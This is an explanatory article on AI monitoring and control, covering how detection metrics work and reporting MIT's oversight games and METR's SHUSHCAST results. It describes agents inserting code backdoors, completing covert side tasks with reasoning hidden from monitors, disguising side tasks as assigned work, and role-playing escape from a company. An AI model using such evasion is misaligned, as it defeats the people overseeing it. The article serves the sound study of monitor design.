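# How the capability gap between an AI monitor and the model it watches affects detection

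## What a monitor is and how its detection is measured

An AI monitor is a language model that reads what another model has written or done and scores how suspicious it looks. Companies that develop AI increasingly use AI agents to do research and train new models. These agents are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent with hidden aims could misuse this role, for instance by sabotaging work on the risks it poses. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how companies guard against this. A monitor reads transcripts of the agents' actions after the fact and flags suspicious activity, which human reviewers then examine to decide what to do about it.

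The monitor is often weaker and cheaper than the model it watches. Researchers have begun to test how well this works by pairing monitors and models of different strengths. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as a detection and how they measure strength.

### Why a weaker model watches a stronger one

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the setting in 2023 in their work on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to defeat its safeguards. The main reason for choosing a weak monitor is trust. Price also matters, since checking every action of every agent is only practical if the monitor is cheap.

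Buck Shlegeris, in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, starts from the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while it waits for a chance to pursue other aims. He knew of no reliable way to test for this directly, but developers can test whether a model has the strategic thinking and the knowledge of its own situation that such deception would require. They might train it on quiz questions about how a deceptive model ought to act, or about what share of its code a human reads before the code runs, then test it on questions they held back. A model that still does badly is very unlikely to be deceiving anyone, but the quiz cannot show whether a model that does well is harmless.

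Shlegeris calls a model trusted if developers are sure it is not working against them, and untrusted if they cannot be sure, even though it may be perfectly well behaved. Developers therefore trust weak models by default, as *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, a later essay that builds on his, also observes. If the line between the two groups stays at a fixed level of ability while the best models improve, the gap between monitor and monitored model grows with each generation. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay disputed how the line is drawn, objecting that a model trained by reinforcement learning could spread its planning over many steps, so a test of what a model can work out in a single pass would wrongly classify some models as trusted.

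Humans are the other source of trusted judgement, but they are expensive and slow. Shlegeris proposed that a trusted model read each command before the untrusted model runs it, and pass a few to a person. He guessed that by the time AI makes the leading laboratories work ten times faster, untrusted models will be roughly as intelligent as humans and trusted models somewhat less so.

A monitor can fail because it secretly works against the people using it or because it lacks skill, and *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* distinguishes the two. Detection experiments usually assume that the monitor is trustworthy and measure its competence. For example, *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) assumes that its monitor is aligned and reliable, so every miss counts as a failure of skill.

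### From a suspicion score to a verdict

The monitor's raw output is a numerical score. Ben-Levi and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asks its monitors for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, asks the monitor to answer yes or no to whether a piece of code contains a backdoor, and uses the difference between the model's internal weights for "yes" and "no" as the score. Weak models often cannot produce a usable number when asked for one, and this method does not require them to.

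A threshold turns the number into a verdict: the monitor flags whatever scores above it. The catch rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at best leaves them where they were, so a catch rate means little until one knows the false positive rate that came with it. Ben-Levi and colleagues write the aim as

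$$\max_{M}\ \Pr[s > q_\alpha \mid \text{bad}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s > q_\alpha \mid \text{innocent}] \le \alpha$$

where *s* is the score that monitor *M* gives to a run and *q*<sub>α</sub> is the threshold at which the false positive rate comes to α. One fixes the number of false alarms that the human reviewers can bear and then looks for the monitor that catches most within that limit.

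The limit on false positives has to be low because sabotage is presumably rare. If a monitor with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% catch rate checks 1,000 innocent runs and 10 sabotaged ones, it raises 50 false alarms and 8 true ones, so only 8 of the 58 flags, about 14%, are real. With 100,000 innocent runs and the same 10 sabotaged ones, it would raise 5,000 false alarms, and only about 1 flag in 600 would be real. In the smaller example, a false positive rate of 1% would make 8 of 18 flags real if the catch rate stayed at 80%. The catch rate usually drops, though, because a stricter threshold also lets more sabotage through.

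One threshold will not suit every monitor. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of the same coding sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process and made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference rating was 8. GPT-5.5 rated the session 7, Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 of these three flags the session, although Sonnet 4.6 also correctly identified the violation but rated it as minor.

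METR deals with this by setting a separate threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor, so that the monitor flags 5% of the agent's innocent runs. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a run that the monitor rated 85% likely to be innocent would still have been flagged. Detection then depends on how well the monitor ranks bad runs above innocent ones, and a tendency to score everything high or low no longer affects the result. This method adds noise, because with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the 5% threshold falls. METR's confidence intervals are at most about 10 percentage points wide when the threshold is treated as fixed, but around 50 points wide in the worst cases when uncertainty about the threshold is included.

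Outside the laboratory, the monitor is also only one of several stages, and later filters can discard a transcript that it flagged. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts the company constructs to contain the kind of harm it fears, but not how many of these reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

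### AUROC and pAUC

The catch rate at a 5% false positive rate is one point on a curve. The full curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is called the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counted as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

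Most of that area lies at false positive rates too high for any reviewer to accept. Suppose a monitor ranks 60% of the bad runs above every innocent run and places the other 40% at random among the innocent runs. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and at a 5% false positive rate it catches 62% of the bad runs. Now suppose a second monitor ranks every bad run above the least suspicious 60% of innocent runs, but places it at random among the rest. Its AUROC is also 0.8, but at a 5% false positive rate it catches only 12.5% of the bad runs.

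The partial area, or pAUC, avoids this by averaging the catch rate only over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Jha uses it because people with a realistic budget will only audit the top of the ranking. The measure is also used outside AI safety. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) applies it, with the same 10% limit, to detecting abnormal machine sounds. In that form, one pairs every abnormal sample with each of the highest-scoring 10% of normal samples and calculates the share of pairs in which the abnormal sample scores higher.

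Random scoring gives a pAUC of 0.05, for a simple reason. If scores have nothing to do with guilt, a threshold that flags 3% of innocent runs also flags 3% of bad ones, and the same goes for any other percentage. The catch rate *C*(*f*) at false positive rate *f* is then just *f*, and

$$\text{pAUC} = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_0^{0.1} C(f)\,df = \frac{1}{0.1}\cdot\frac{0.1^2}{2} = 0.05.$$

The two monitors with an AUROC of 0.8 have pAUCs of 0.62 and 0.125. A pAUC of 0.5 means that the monitor catches half of the bad samples on average while flagging very few innocent ones, even though an AUROC of 0.5 would be a poor result.

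### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how much stronger the monitored model is than the monitor on some stated measure, expressed as a difference or a ratio. Researchers have used several measures, and a gap that is wide on one may be narrow on another.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, is a poor guide to skill. The largest model in Jha's pool of monitors, OLMo-2-32B with 32 billion parameters, reached a pAUC of 0.166 on backdoored code, while Qwen3.6-27B reached 0.803 with fewer parameters. The developers of many of the strongest models don't publish a parameter count. Jha could say that his monitors were far weaker than the model that wrote the backdoors, but could not express the gap as a ratio.

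Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Elo scores fitted to those votes place many models on one scale, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that voters prefer one model to the other. But voters judge answers to their own questions, and tone and layout can sway them. The scores only indirectly reflect a model's skill at finding or hiding a flaw in a long program.

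METR's time horizon is closer to the work that agents do. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR expresses the gap as the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's, so a four-hour agent and a one-hour monitor have a ratio of 4. However, the horizon is measured mostly on software tasks that the model carries out itself, which differs from reading another model's transcript for signs of a second purpose. Some of the horizons METR uses are also lower-confidence estimates.

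The remaining option is to measure the monitor's detection skill directly. Jha scores each monitor on a separate set of samples from the same task before testing it. This captures the relevant skill better than any general measure could, but the monitored model has no score on that scale, so the gap between the two can't be calculated as a difference or a ratio. A developer also can't use this measure to predict how well a monitor will do on a new kind of task.

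None of these measures includes skill at concealment. METR did not train its agents to hide what they were doing, and sees no strong reason to think that ordinary training teaches models to do so. A model can therefore be far more capable than its monitor overall and still act in ways that reveal what it is doing.

### Three ways for a gap to widen

The same gap can arise in different ways. The figures below are invented and start from a monitor with a time horizon of one hour.

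| Change | Monitor's horizon | Monitored model's horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 |
| Weaker monitor | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 16 |
| Stronger monitored model | 1 hour | 16 hours | 16 |
| Both improve, the monitored model faster | 2 hours | 32 hours | 16 |

A 15-minute monitor may no longer be able to follow the transcript. A one-hour monitor watching a stronger model is as good at reading transcripts as before, but the sabotage may be better hidden. Developers will mostly be in the situation in the last row, where both models improve from year to year. Results from experiments that change only one model don't apply to that situation without further assumptions.

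The most important assumption is about how fast two skills rise with general capability. The monitor slope, *b*, is the rate for skill at detecting, and the attacker slope, *a*, is the rate for skill at going undetected. Suppose, as a simplification, that detection depends on *bM* − *aA*, where *M* and *A* are the capabilities of the monitor and the monitored model. If the gap *g* = *A* − *M* is fixed, this expression equals (*b* − *a*)*M* − *ag*. As both models get stronger, detection then improves if *b* is greater than *a* and worsens if *b* is less than *a*, even though the gap stays the same.

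### Absolute threshold or relative gap

In the online discussion of a 2025 paper on monitoring, a researcher suspected that a good monitor needs some baseline of ability, including the capacity to consider that what it has been told is false, and that models below the frontier often lacked it. He drew on his group's work on debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a third that acts as judge. Weak judges had trouble taking seriously the idea that a debater might be lying to them, and often believed the dishonest one despite clear evidence. Changing the prompt did not help much, but using a more capable judge mostly solved the problem. If he is right, getting the monitor past this threshold should be a developer's first priority, and the size of the capability gap would matter less.

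One of the paper's co-authors was less hopeful about weak monitors in general. He thought training would improve them but would not fully solve the problem of increasingly capable and stealthy models unless developers also limited those models to tasks simple enough for the monitor to follow. On this view, no fixed level of ability would keep a monitor safe to rely on permanently.

Some evidence suggests that weak monitors misread the text they are given. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell from an agent's unfinished reasoning that it will comply with a prompt injection, which is text planted in the agent's reading material to redirect it. On banking tasks, with 30% of the reasoning to read, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, against an estimated ceiling of 0.78. Strong monitors came close to the ceiling in most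 settings. In 33 cases, the first half of the reasoning already settled that the agent would comply, but both weak monitors gave low scores to 9 of them. These results could reflect either a threshold in absolute ability or the relative gap between monitor and agent, because replacing a weak monitor with a strong one raises its ability and narrows the gap at the same time. The DeepSeek model's shortfall on the banking tasks also fell by more than half when it first had to predict the agent's next action, so any threshold depends partly on how the monitor is prompted.

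Testing monitors against agents of equal strength would separate the two hypotheses better. For example, both models could have a time horizon of 15 minutes in the first pair, one hour in the second and four hours in the third. If only the relative gap matters, the catch rate should stay level across the pairs. If the monitor has to pass a capability threshold, the catch rate should be poor for weak pairs and jump at some longer horizon. METR has plotted pairs of this kind, with horizons within 10% of each other. A gradual rise would be harder to interpret, since unequal slopes can produce one without any threshold. In that case, a further test could pair a monitor above the supposed threshold with progressively stronger agents. A stable catch rate would support the threshold hypothesis, while a steady fall would support the gap hypothesis.

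### Attempts that fail on their own

Such comparisons can still go wrong if the agents differ in how often their sabotage works. METR gives its agents a side task, a second task to complete without the monitor noticing, and reports the "percent uncaught": the share of all runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor does not flag it. This is a product of two quantities,

$$u = w\,(1 - c),$$

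where *w* is the share of attempts that work and *c* is the catch rate among those. Suppose that a monitor misses 30% of working attempts whichever agent it reads. An agent that completes half of its side tasks gets 15% of its attempts through. One that completes 91% of them, as GPT-5 did in METR's test, gets 27% through. The figure has nearly doubled and the monitor is exactly as good as it was.

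Refusals have a similar effect. o3-pro almost always refused several of METR's side tasks, which lowers its percent uncaught for reasons unrelated to the monitors' skill. METR therefore also reports results for only the runs in which the side task succeeded. These results are a better measure of the monitor's skill, while the percentage uncaught across all attempts is a better guide to the expected harm. However, a weak agent succeeds mainly at easy side tasks, which may be easier or harder to spot than difficult ones, so the successful runs of a weak and a strong agent contain different mixes of tasks. For a similar reason, METR warns against directly comparing its figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

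In Jha's data, a backdoored sample is by definition one that passes the visible tests and fails on a hidden input. Every attempt in the data therefore works, and the problem does not arise in this form. The data exclude any failed attempts the models made along the way, so the catch rates cannot show how often a stronger model would have produced a working backdoor.

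## The MIT study of oversight games, including backdoored code

Whether detection keeps working as models improve depends on the monitor slope and the attacker slope. To measure both, Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 14 language models play four games in which an overseer, called Guard, tries to stop an attacker, called Houdini. In the backdoored code game, the overseer is an ordinary monitor. In the others, it judges a debate, looks for a traitor in a group or plans the security of a fictional AI company.

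Every model plays both overseer and attacker, and with few exceptions every overseer meets every attacker, which makes up to 196 pairings per game. This design measures both slopes on a common scale. An experiment that changes only the monitor, or only the monitored model, can measure at most one of them.

The team measures general capability by a model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena. The widest gap in the data is 274 points, between the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B (1103), and the strongest, ChatGPT-4o (1377). With that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. The team ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and developers now use much stronger models than any in the study.

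### Two Elo scores for each model

In addition to its Arena score, each model gets two Elo scores for each game, one as overseer and one as attacker, since a model that is good at finding flaws may be bad at hiding them. The chance that the overseer wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_O)/400}}$$

where *E*<sub>O</sub> is the overseer's score and *E*<sub>A</sub> the attacker's. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer that leads by 200 points wins 76% of games, and one that leads by 400 points wins 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess.

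The team chose the scores that best reproduce the observed win rates across all pairings. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every score in a game changes nothing. An overseer score of 1200 in one game therefore can't be compared with 1200 in another. The difference between an overseer's score and an attacker's score in the same game can be interpreted directly.

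Using a single number per role is a strong simplification, because it implies that if one overseer does better than another against some attacker, it does better against all of them. A monitor that was unusually good at reading code from its own family of models would be an exception, but its score would reflect only its average performance across attackers.

### From general skill to skill at a game

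Engels and colleagues then ask how these game-specific scores depend on general capability. They propose a curve in three parts. A model that is too weak to play at all sits on a floor, where some extra general ability makes no difference. Above a certain level, its game score rises in a straight line. Once it plays as well as the game allows, it reaches a ceiling. With *x* as the general Elo score, the curve is

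$$E(x) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & x \le x_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + s\,(x - x_1) & x_1 < x < x_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & x \ge x_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope *s* is the number of game points a model gains per point of general Elo. The team illustrates the floor with a toddler who can't make legal chess moves, and the ceiling with noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. For a monitor, the floor makes precise the idea that detection requires some minimum ability.

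A given set of models may not span all three parts of the curve, so the team fitted four shapes to each set of scores: a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and the full curve. It chose among them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Under this criterion, adding a floor or a ceiling is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

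The team used a simple counting game to check that the full curve occurs at all. Two players count upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by ending turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs competed.

All three parts of the curve appeared. The weakest models' programs often broke the rules, and their scores were flat. For stronger models, scores rose roughly linearly, then levelled off once the programs reliably followed the winning strategy. On that upper plateau, scores were higher for going first than for going second, as expected in a game the first player can always win. A few weak models scored above the curve, which Engels and colleagues attributed to flaws in the Arena score.

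This is a fair test of the curve's shape, but an easy one, because perfect play in the counting game is known and a short program can achieve it. Nobody knows the best possible performance at finding backdoors in code, or whether today's models are near it.

### The Backdoor Code game

The game uses 225 correct Python solutions to competition-level problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises. The attacker receives a problem and its solution. It generates several possible backdoors, picks one, edits the solution to insert it, and names an input that should trigger it. The attacker has no access to the tests that the program has to pass.

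The attacker wins if the edited program passes all the original tests, gives a different output from the original program on the input the attacker named, and isn't flagged by the monitor. A backdoor that meets the first two conditions counts as working, whether or not the monitor notices it. The attacker gets up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor. If all five fail, it loses the game without the monitor reading anything.

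The researchers remove all comments from the edited code, then show it to the monitor along with the problem. The monitor judges the code clean or corrupt five times, and the majority decides. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the monitor has. If the judgements were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If each had a 30% chance, the majority would be right only 16% of the time.

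The overseers' line has a higher intercept than the attackers' line, which means that the game favours overseers at the capability levels the team tested. Even the strongest attackers barely passed a 50% win rate against the weakest overseers.

The attackers' scores rose steeply with general capability, while the overseers' scores hardly rose. Overseers of very different strength won at similar rates against the same attacker, ChatGPT-4o. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team infers that a future model could be better as an attacker than as an overseer, unless attackers' scores soon level off.

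The flat overseer line is hard to interpret because the win rate counts only the monitor's verdicts on edited programs, so a monitor that flagged every program would never lose. The monitor's instructions are to let legitimate code pass, but the win rate doesn't depend on whether it does. The game therefore measures a catch rate at an unknown false positive rate. A weak monitor that flags everything could score as well as a strong one that discriminates, so the line could look flat even if strong monitors were much better at telling backdoored code from innocent code. The instructions also describe the kinds of change to look for, which may help weak monitors more than strong ones.

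### Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors

The attacker line is steep because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, which won them more games. Writing a working backdoor is difficult because the hidden tests are thorough and the attacker has to guess what they cover, and models of all strengths often failed. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors and held the monitor fixed, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool it.

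This effect can be large in Elo terms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor catches 40% of working backdoors, whichever model wrote them. An attacker that produces a working backdoor for 80% of the problems would then rate about 330 points higher than one that does so for only 20%.

So the attacker slope in this game mostly measures programming skill, and "skill at going undetected" is a poor name for it. Engels and colleagues count all attempts, as METR's percent uncaught does. For working backdoors alone, the slope is close to zero. This is the slope to compare with Jha's test, which contains only working samples.

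However, the flat result for concealment could come from the task, and stronger models may still be better at hiding backdoors. The tests cover ordinary inputs so well that nearly the only edits that survive them are small special cases for particular inputs. Engels and colleagues say that most of the successful backdoors were of this kind and that a human reviewer would usually find them obvious. If every attacker has to use much the same simple device, a more capable one has little chance to show that it can hide things better. The programs are also single files, whereas a backdoor in a real project could be spread over several files or depend on outside software. The team expects such a setting to allow backdoors that are harder to detect.

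### The slopes in Mafia, Debate and Wargames

The other three games look better for the overseer. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly working against them. Both roles improve with general capability, but the villagers improve faster. In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks the winner. On three of the four sets of questions, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth, scores were mostly flat for both roles. One debater always defends the right answer, so a stronger model presumably argues better for the right answer as well as the wrong one. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. Each submits five actions per simulated month, and a third model,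 Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the consequences and decides after five months whether the AI escaped. Overseers improved steadily. The paper describes the attackers' scores as mostly constant, whereas the post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes them as rising more slowly and less regularly than the overseers' scores. Stronger and weaker models proposed much the same mix of escape strategies, which may be why the stronger ones gained so little.

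Backdoor Code is the only one of the four games in which attackers gain more from general capability than overseers do. It is also the game closest to the work that AI agents do inside companies.

### When the gap alone fixes detection

With the Elo model, one can work out exactly when the capability gap is enough to predict how often the overseer wins. Take the rising part of both curves. An overseer with general Elo *M* has a game score of *c*<sub>O</sub> + *bM*, and an attacker with general Elo *A* has a game score of *c*<sub>A</sub> + *aA*, where *b* is the monitor slope, *a* is the attacker slope, and *c*<sub>O</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub> are the intercepts. If the attacker is ahead by a gap *g*, then *A* = *M* + *g*, and the overseer's lead in the game is

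$$E_O - E_A = (c_O - c_A) + (b - a)M - a g.$$

Apart from the intercepts, which are constants for a given game, this is the simplified expression given earlier, and the Elo formula converts it into a win rate. At a fixed gap, the win rate doesn't depend on *M* only if *a* = *b*. If the slopes differ, a statement such as "the monitor wins half the time at a gap of 200" is incomplete without the monitor's capability.

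The next table applies this to an invented game in which the overseer's slope is 0.5, the attacker's slope is 1, and the attacker's intercept is 900 points below the overseer's. The gap is 200 points in every row.

| Overseer's general Elo | Attacker's general Elo | Overseer's game score | Attacker's game score | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1200 | 1400 | 1200 | 76% |
| 1400 | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 50% |
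| 1800 | 2000 | 1800 | 2000 | 24% |

The overseer's win rate falls from 75% to 25% across the three rows, even though the overseer improves from row to row and stays the same distance behind the attacker. The first row would give a developer no warning of this decline. If the attacker slope were also 0.5 and its intercept only 100 points below the overseer's, the overseer would win 50% of games in all three rows.

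Because the slopes are unequal, the effect of a wider gap also depends on which model changes. The gap in the middle row doubles to 400 points if the overseer is weakened to 1200 or the attacker is strengthened to 1800. The weaker overseer loses 100 points of game score and wins 36% of its games. The stronger attacker gains 200 points, and the overseer wins only 24%. An experiment that varied only the monitor would therefore underestimate how fast detection declines as new models come out.

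If the attacker slope is zero, as it roughly was in Debate, the term with *g* vanishes and the result depends only on the overseer's own capability. The win rate would still correlate with the gap, because weaker judges have wider gaps, but knowing the gap would not improve a prediction based on the judge's own score. The same applies to the catch rate for working backdoors if attackers' ability to conceal them varies as little with their general capability as the MIT data suggest.

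Skill floors and ceilings also affect detection. Once an overseer reaches its ceiling, its slope is zero. If the attacker's skill is still rising, detection at a fixed gap then declines as both models become more capable, even if the two slopes were equal before. The derivation also holds when the gap is a ratio of time horizons, provided both skills rise linearly with the logarithm of the horizon.

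### Nested oversight and the 10.0% figure

Nested oversight might handle a capability gap that is too large for a single overseer. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model that developers want to supervise. Engels and colleagues divide the total gap into equal steps and multiply the overseer's chances of winning at each one, because the whole process fails if any step fails.

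With more steps, each step spans a smaller gap and is more likely to succeed, but more steps have to succeed. Suppose, in another invented case, that both slopes are 1, the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an attacker of equal capability, and the total gap is 400 points. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time individually and 58% together. The overall chance falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four. If the overseer has no such advantage, dividing the same gap into two steps lowers the overall chance from 9% to 6%.

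In the real games, the best number of steps grew with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, nested oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The chance of success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, according to the post. These figures depend on the assumption that the overseer's victory at one step makes the overseen model fit to supervise the next. This is a large assumption, because catching a model's backdoor gives little reason to trust that model.

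All of these are extrapolations, because no pair of models in the experiment was more than 274 points apart. The Backdoor Code result can be roughly checked against the observed games, in which the strongest attackers won about half of their games against the weakest overseers. If the best chain of overseers succeeds only 10.0% of the time, a single overseer facing the full gap can succeed no more often than that, so attackers must win at least nine games in ten. Raising the attackers' odds from even to nine to one takes 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 9, or about 380 points of game score.

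The slope the attackers' line needs for this depends on where the gap begins. If the overseer is the weakest model in the pool, at 1103, the attacker is at 1503, only 126 points above the strongest attacker the team tested, and it would have to gain about three game points for every point of general Elo. If the overseer is as strong as ChatGPT-4o, at 1377, the attacker is at 1777, and a gain of about one game point per general point would be enough, because overseers' scores were nearly flat. The weakest attackers in the existing data would have won fewer than 1% of their games against the weakest overseers with the steeper line and about 18% with the shallower one.

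A more serious problem is that the attackers' gains have a limit. Within the tested range, attackers gained by writing working backdoors more often, and they can't do better than succeeding every time. Once they do, their win rate equals the share of backdoors that the monitor misses. Engels and colleagues call one of ChatGPT-4o's backdoors highly successful because only three of 14 overseers (about 21%) identified it, so overseers presumably caught the typical working backdoor more often. As long as they continue to do so, the overseers' success rate can't fall to 10.0%, however reliably future attackers produce working code.

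The prediction would come true only if stronger models became better at concealment, and the experiment showed no sign of this. They might well do so in tasks that leave more room for it, but the 10.0% would then be right for a reason not found in the data. The calculation extends the rising line without accounting for the point at which the cause of the rise stops operating, so the figure is probably too pessimistic for this game and is of little use for predicting results in others.

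Even the observed results would be inadequate as a safeguard. A monitor that loses up to half of its games falls far short of the standards that Engels and colleagues cite from other industries, such as the US limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operating a nuclear reactor. They add that an error rate below 1% could be disastrous if the model were editing the code of an organisation critical to national security.

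### Prompted attackers and an imperfect scale

All of the attackers inserted backdoors or planned escapes because the researchers told them to. A model pursuing such an aim on its own might choose its moments more carefully, or might give up more easily. Engels and colleagues raise this concern most directly about Wargames, warning that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In that game, the attacker only has to write a plan that convinces the narrator. The team also adjusted the rules several times to make the game harder for attackers, so the overall escape rate reflects the game's design as much as the players' ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku regularly refused to take part, so the team left it out.

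Every slope in the study depends on Arena scores, which are an imperfect measure of general capability. If the scores contain random error, a fitted line will be flatter than the true relationship between capability and skill. The error should flatten the overseers' and attackers' lines by about the same proportion, since both use the same Arena scores. The finding that attackers gain more than overseers in Backdoor Code would still hold, but both true slopes would be steeper than the fitted ones, and the difference between them would be larger.

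## METR's test of monitors on agents with hidden side tasks

In the MIT backdoor game, each attack was an edit to a single short program, and a monitor that flagged everything could never lose. SHUSHCAST, an evaluation that METR published in January 2026 and last corrected in July, is closer to the conditions inside AI companies. The monitored models are agents that use tools over many steps, and each monitor may flag only about 5% of innocent runs. The researchers varied both the agent and the monitor, and measured the capability gap between them by time horizon.

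METR hopes to quantify how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the model it watches (*Progress Report*, 2025). SHUSHCAST is an early prototype and doesn't yet provide that figure.

### Main tasks and side tasks

Each agent receives an ordinary main task and a side task. *SHADE-Arena*, a 2025 evaluation by researchers at Anthropic, Scale AI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, had already used this design, and all of its side tasks were harmful. METR uses the side task as a stand-in for sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In both, an agent secretly does something other than what the user asked for.

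The six main tasks come from HCAST, the set of software tasks that METR mostly uses to measure time horizons. The shortest is a Wikipedia lookup that takes a person about two minutes. In another, the agent has to determine the structure of an unknown molecule. Three are versions of one puzzle, in which the agent has to get a secret out of a small language model. The longest is an exercise from a machine learning course. METR lists it at 480 minutes in a table but gives four hours as the maximum in the text.

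There are nine side tasks:

| Kind of side task | Number | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Counting items in a short list | 2 | 9 to 30 seconds |
| Copying a line of text | 1 | 1 minute |
| Looking up a fact | 1 | 1 minute |
| Installing software, once harmless and once with a known security flaw | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Running a tool, once harmless and once a tool that searches for security weaknesses | 2 | 3 minutes |
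| Solving a hard mathematical puzzle | 1 | 2 hours |

METR employees estimated most of these times and timed people on only one main task and one side task. Eight of the nine side tasks take three minutes or less, and only two would be alarming in themselves, so the monitors mostly have to notice that the agent has departed from its assignment. They might react more strongly to real sabotage than to a side task such as counting fruit, so the catch rates don't carry over directly to more dangerous behaviour.

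The monitor reads the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task, and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Actions that the main task would normally involve, even hacking, don't count as suspicious, and neither does refusing to do it. METR sets the threshold for each monitor-agent pair from innocent runs, in which the same agent has only a main task, and reports the percent uncaught.

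The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some reason at length before acting, and METR tested some of these agents both with their reasoning visible to the monitor and with it hidden.

### Longer horizons help monitors and agents

METR found that when agents' reasoning was hidden, monitors with longer time horizons were better at catching a given agent. Agents with longer time horizons were better at completing side tasks without being flagged.

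Stronger monitors did better in METR's test, but in the MIT game stronger overseers hardly did better than weak ones. One likely reason is that SHUSHCAST controls false positives, so a weak monitor gains nothing by being suspicious of everything. The tasks also differ, since an agent's transcript is much longer than a program from a coding competition and gives a weak monitor more chances to lose track.

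The trend among agents is harder to interpret because part of it reflects how often each agent completes the side task. METR's results for successful side tasks alone remove that effect. The difference is small for GPT-5, which completed 91% of its side tasks. When monitors couldn't see its reasoning, they missed an average of 48% of its successful runs, so roughly 44% of all its attempts (0.91 × 0.48) succeeded without being caught.

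A larger complication is that only the newer agents could reason privately. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no separate reasoning, so the monitor saw everything they wrote, and they often mentioned the side task openly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could mention it in reasoning that METR withheld from the monitor. The newer agents thus had both longer horizons and private reasoning. METR acknowledges that this handicaps the older models, and may give them a hidden scratchpad in future. If GPT-4o were caught much less often with a scratchpad, some of the apparent effect of capability would be due to what the monitor was allowed to read.

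Few of the agents were subtle. Even with its reasoning hidden, GPT-5 often acted suspiciously, such as by repeating a conspicuous command and then inspecting the result. Agents occasionally passed off the side task as part of the main task, and every monitor gave a low score to one such run by o3-pro. METR considers runs like this fairly rare. The trend across agents therefore mostly reflects differences between careless agents and slightly less careless ones, and is weak evidence about what happens when a strong agent hides its work well.

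### What the time-horizon ratio predicts

When the monitor can't read the agent's reasoning, it tends to miss a larger share of side tasks when the ratio of the agent's time horizon to its own is higher. METR concludes that this ratio "seems predictive" of whether a side task gets past the monitor. This is the most direct evidence so far that a wider capability gap goes with worse detection.

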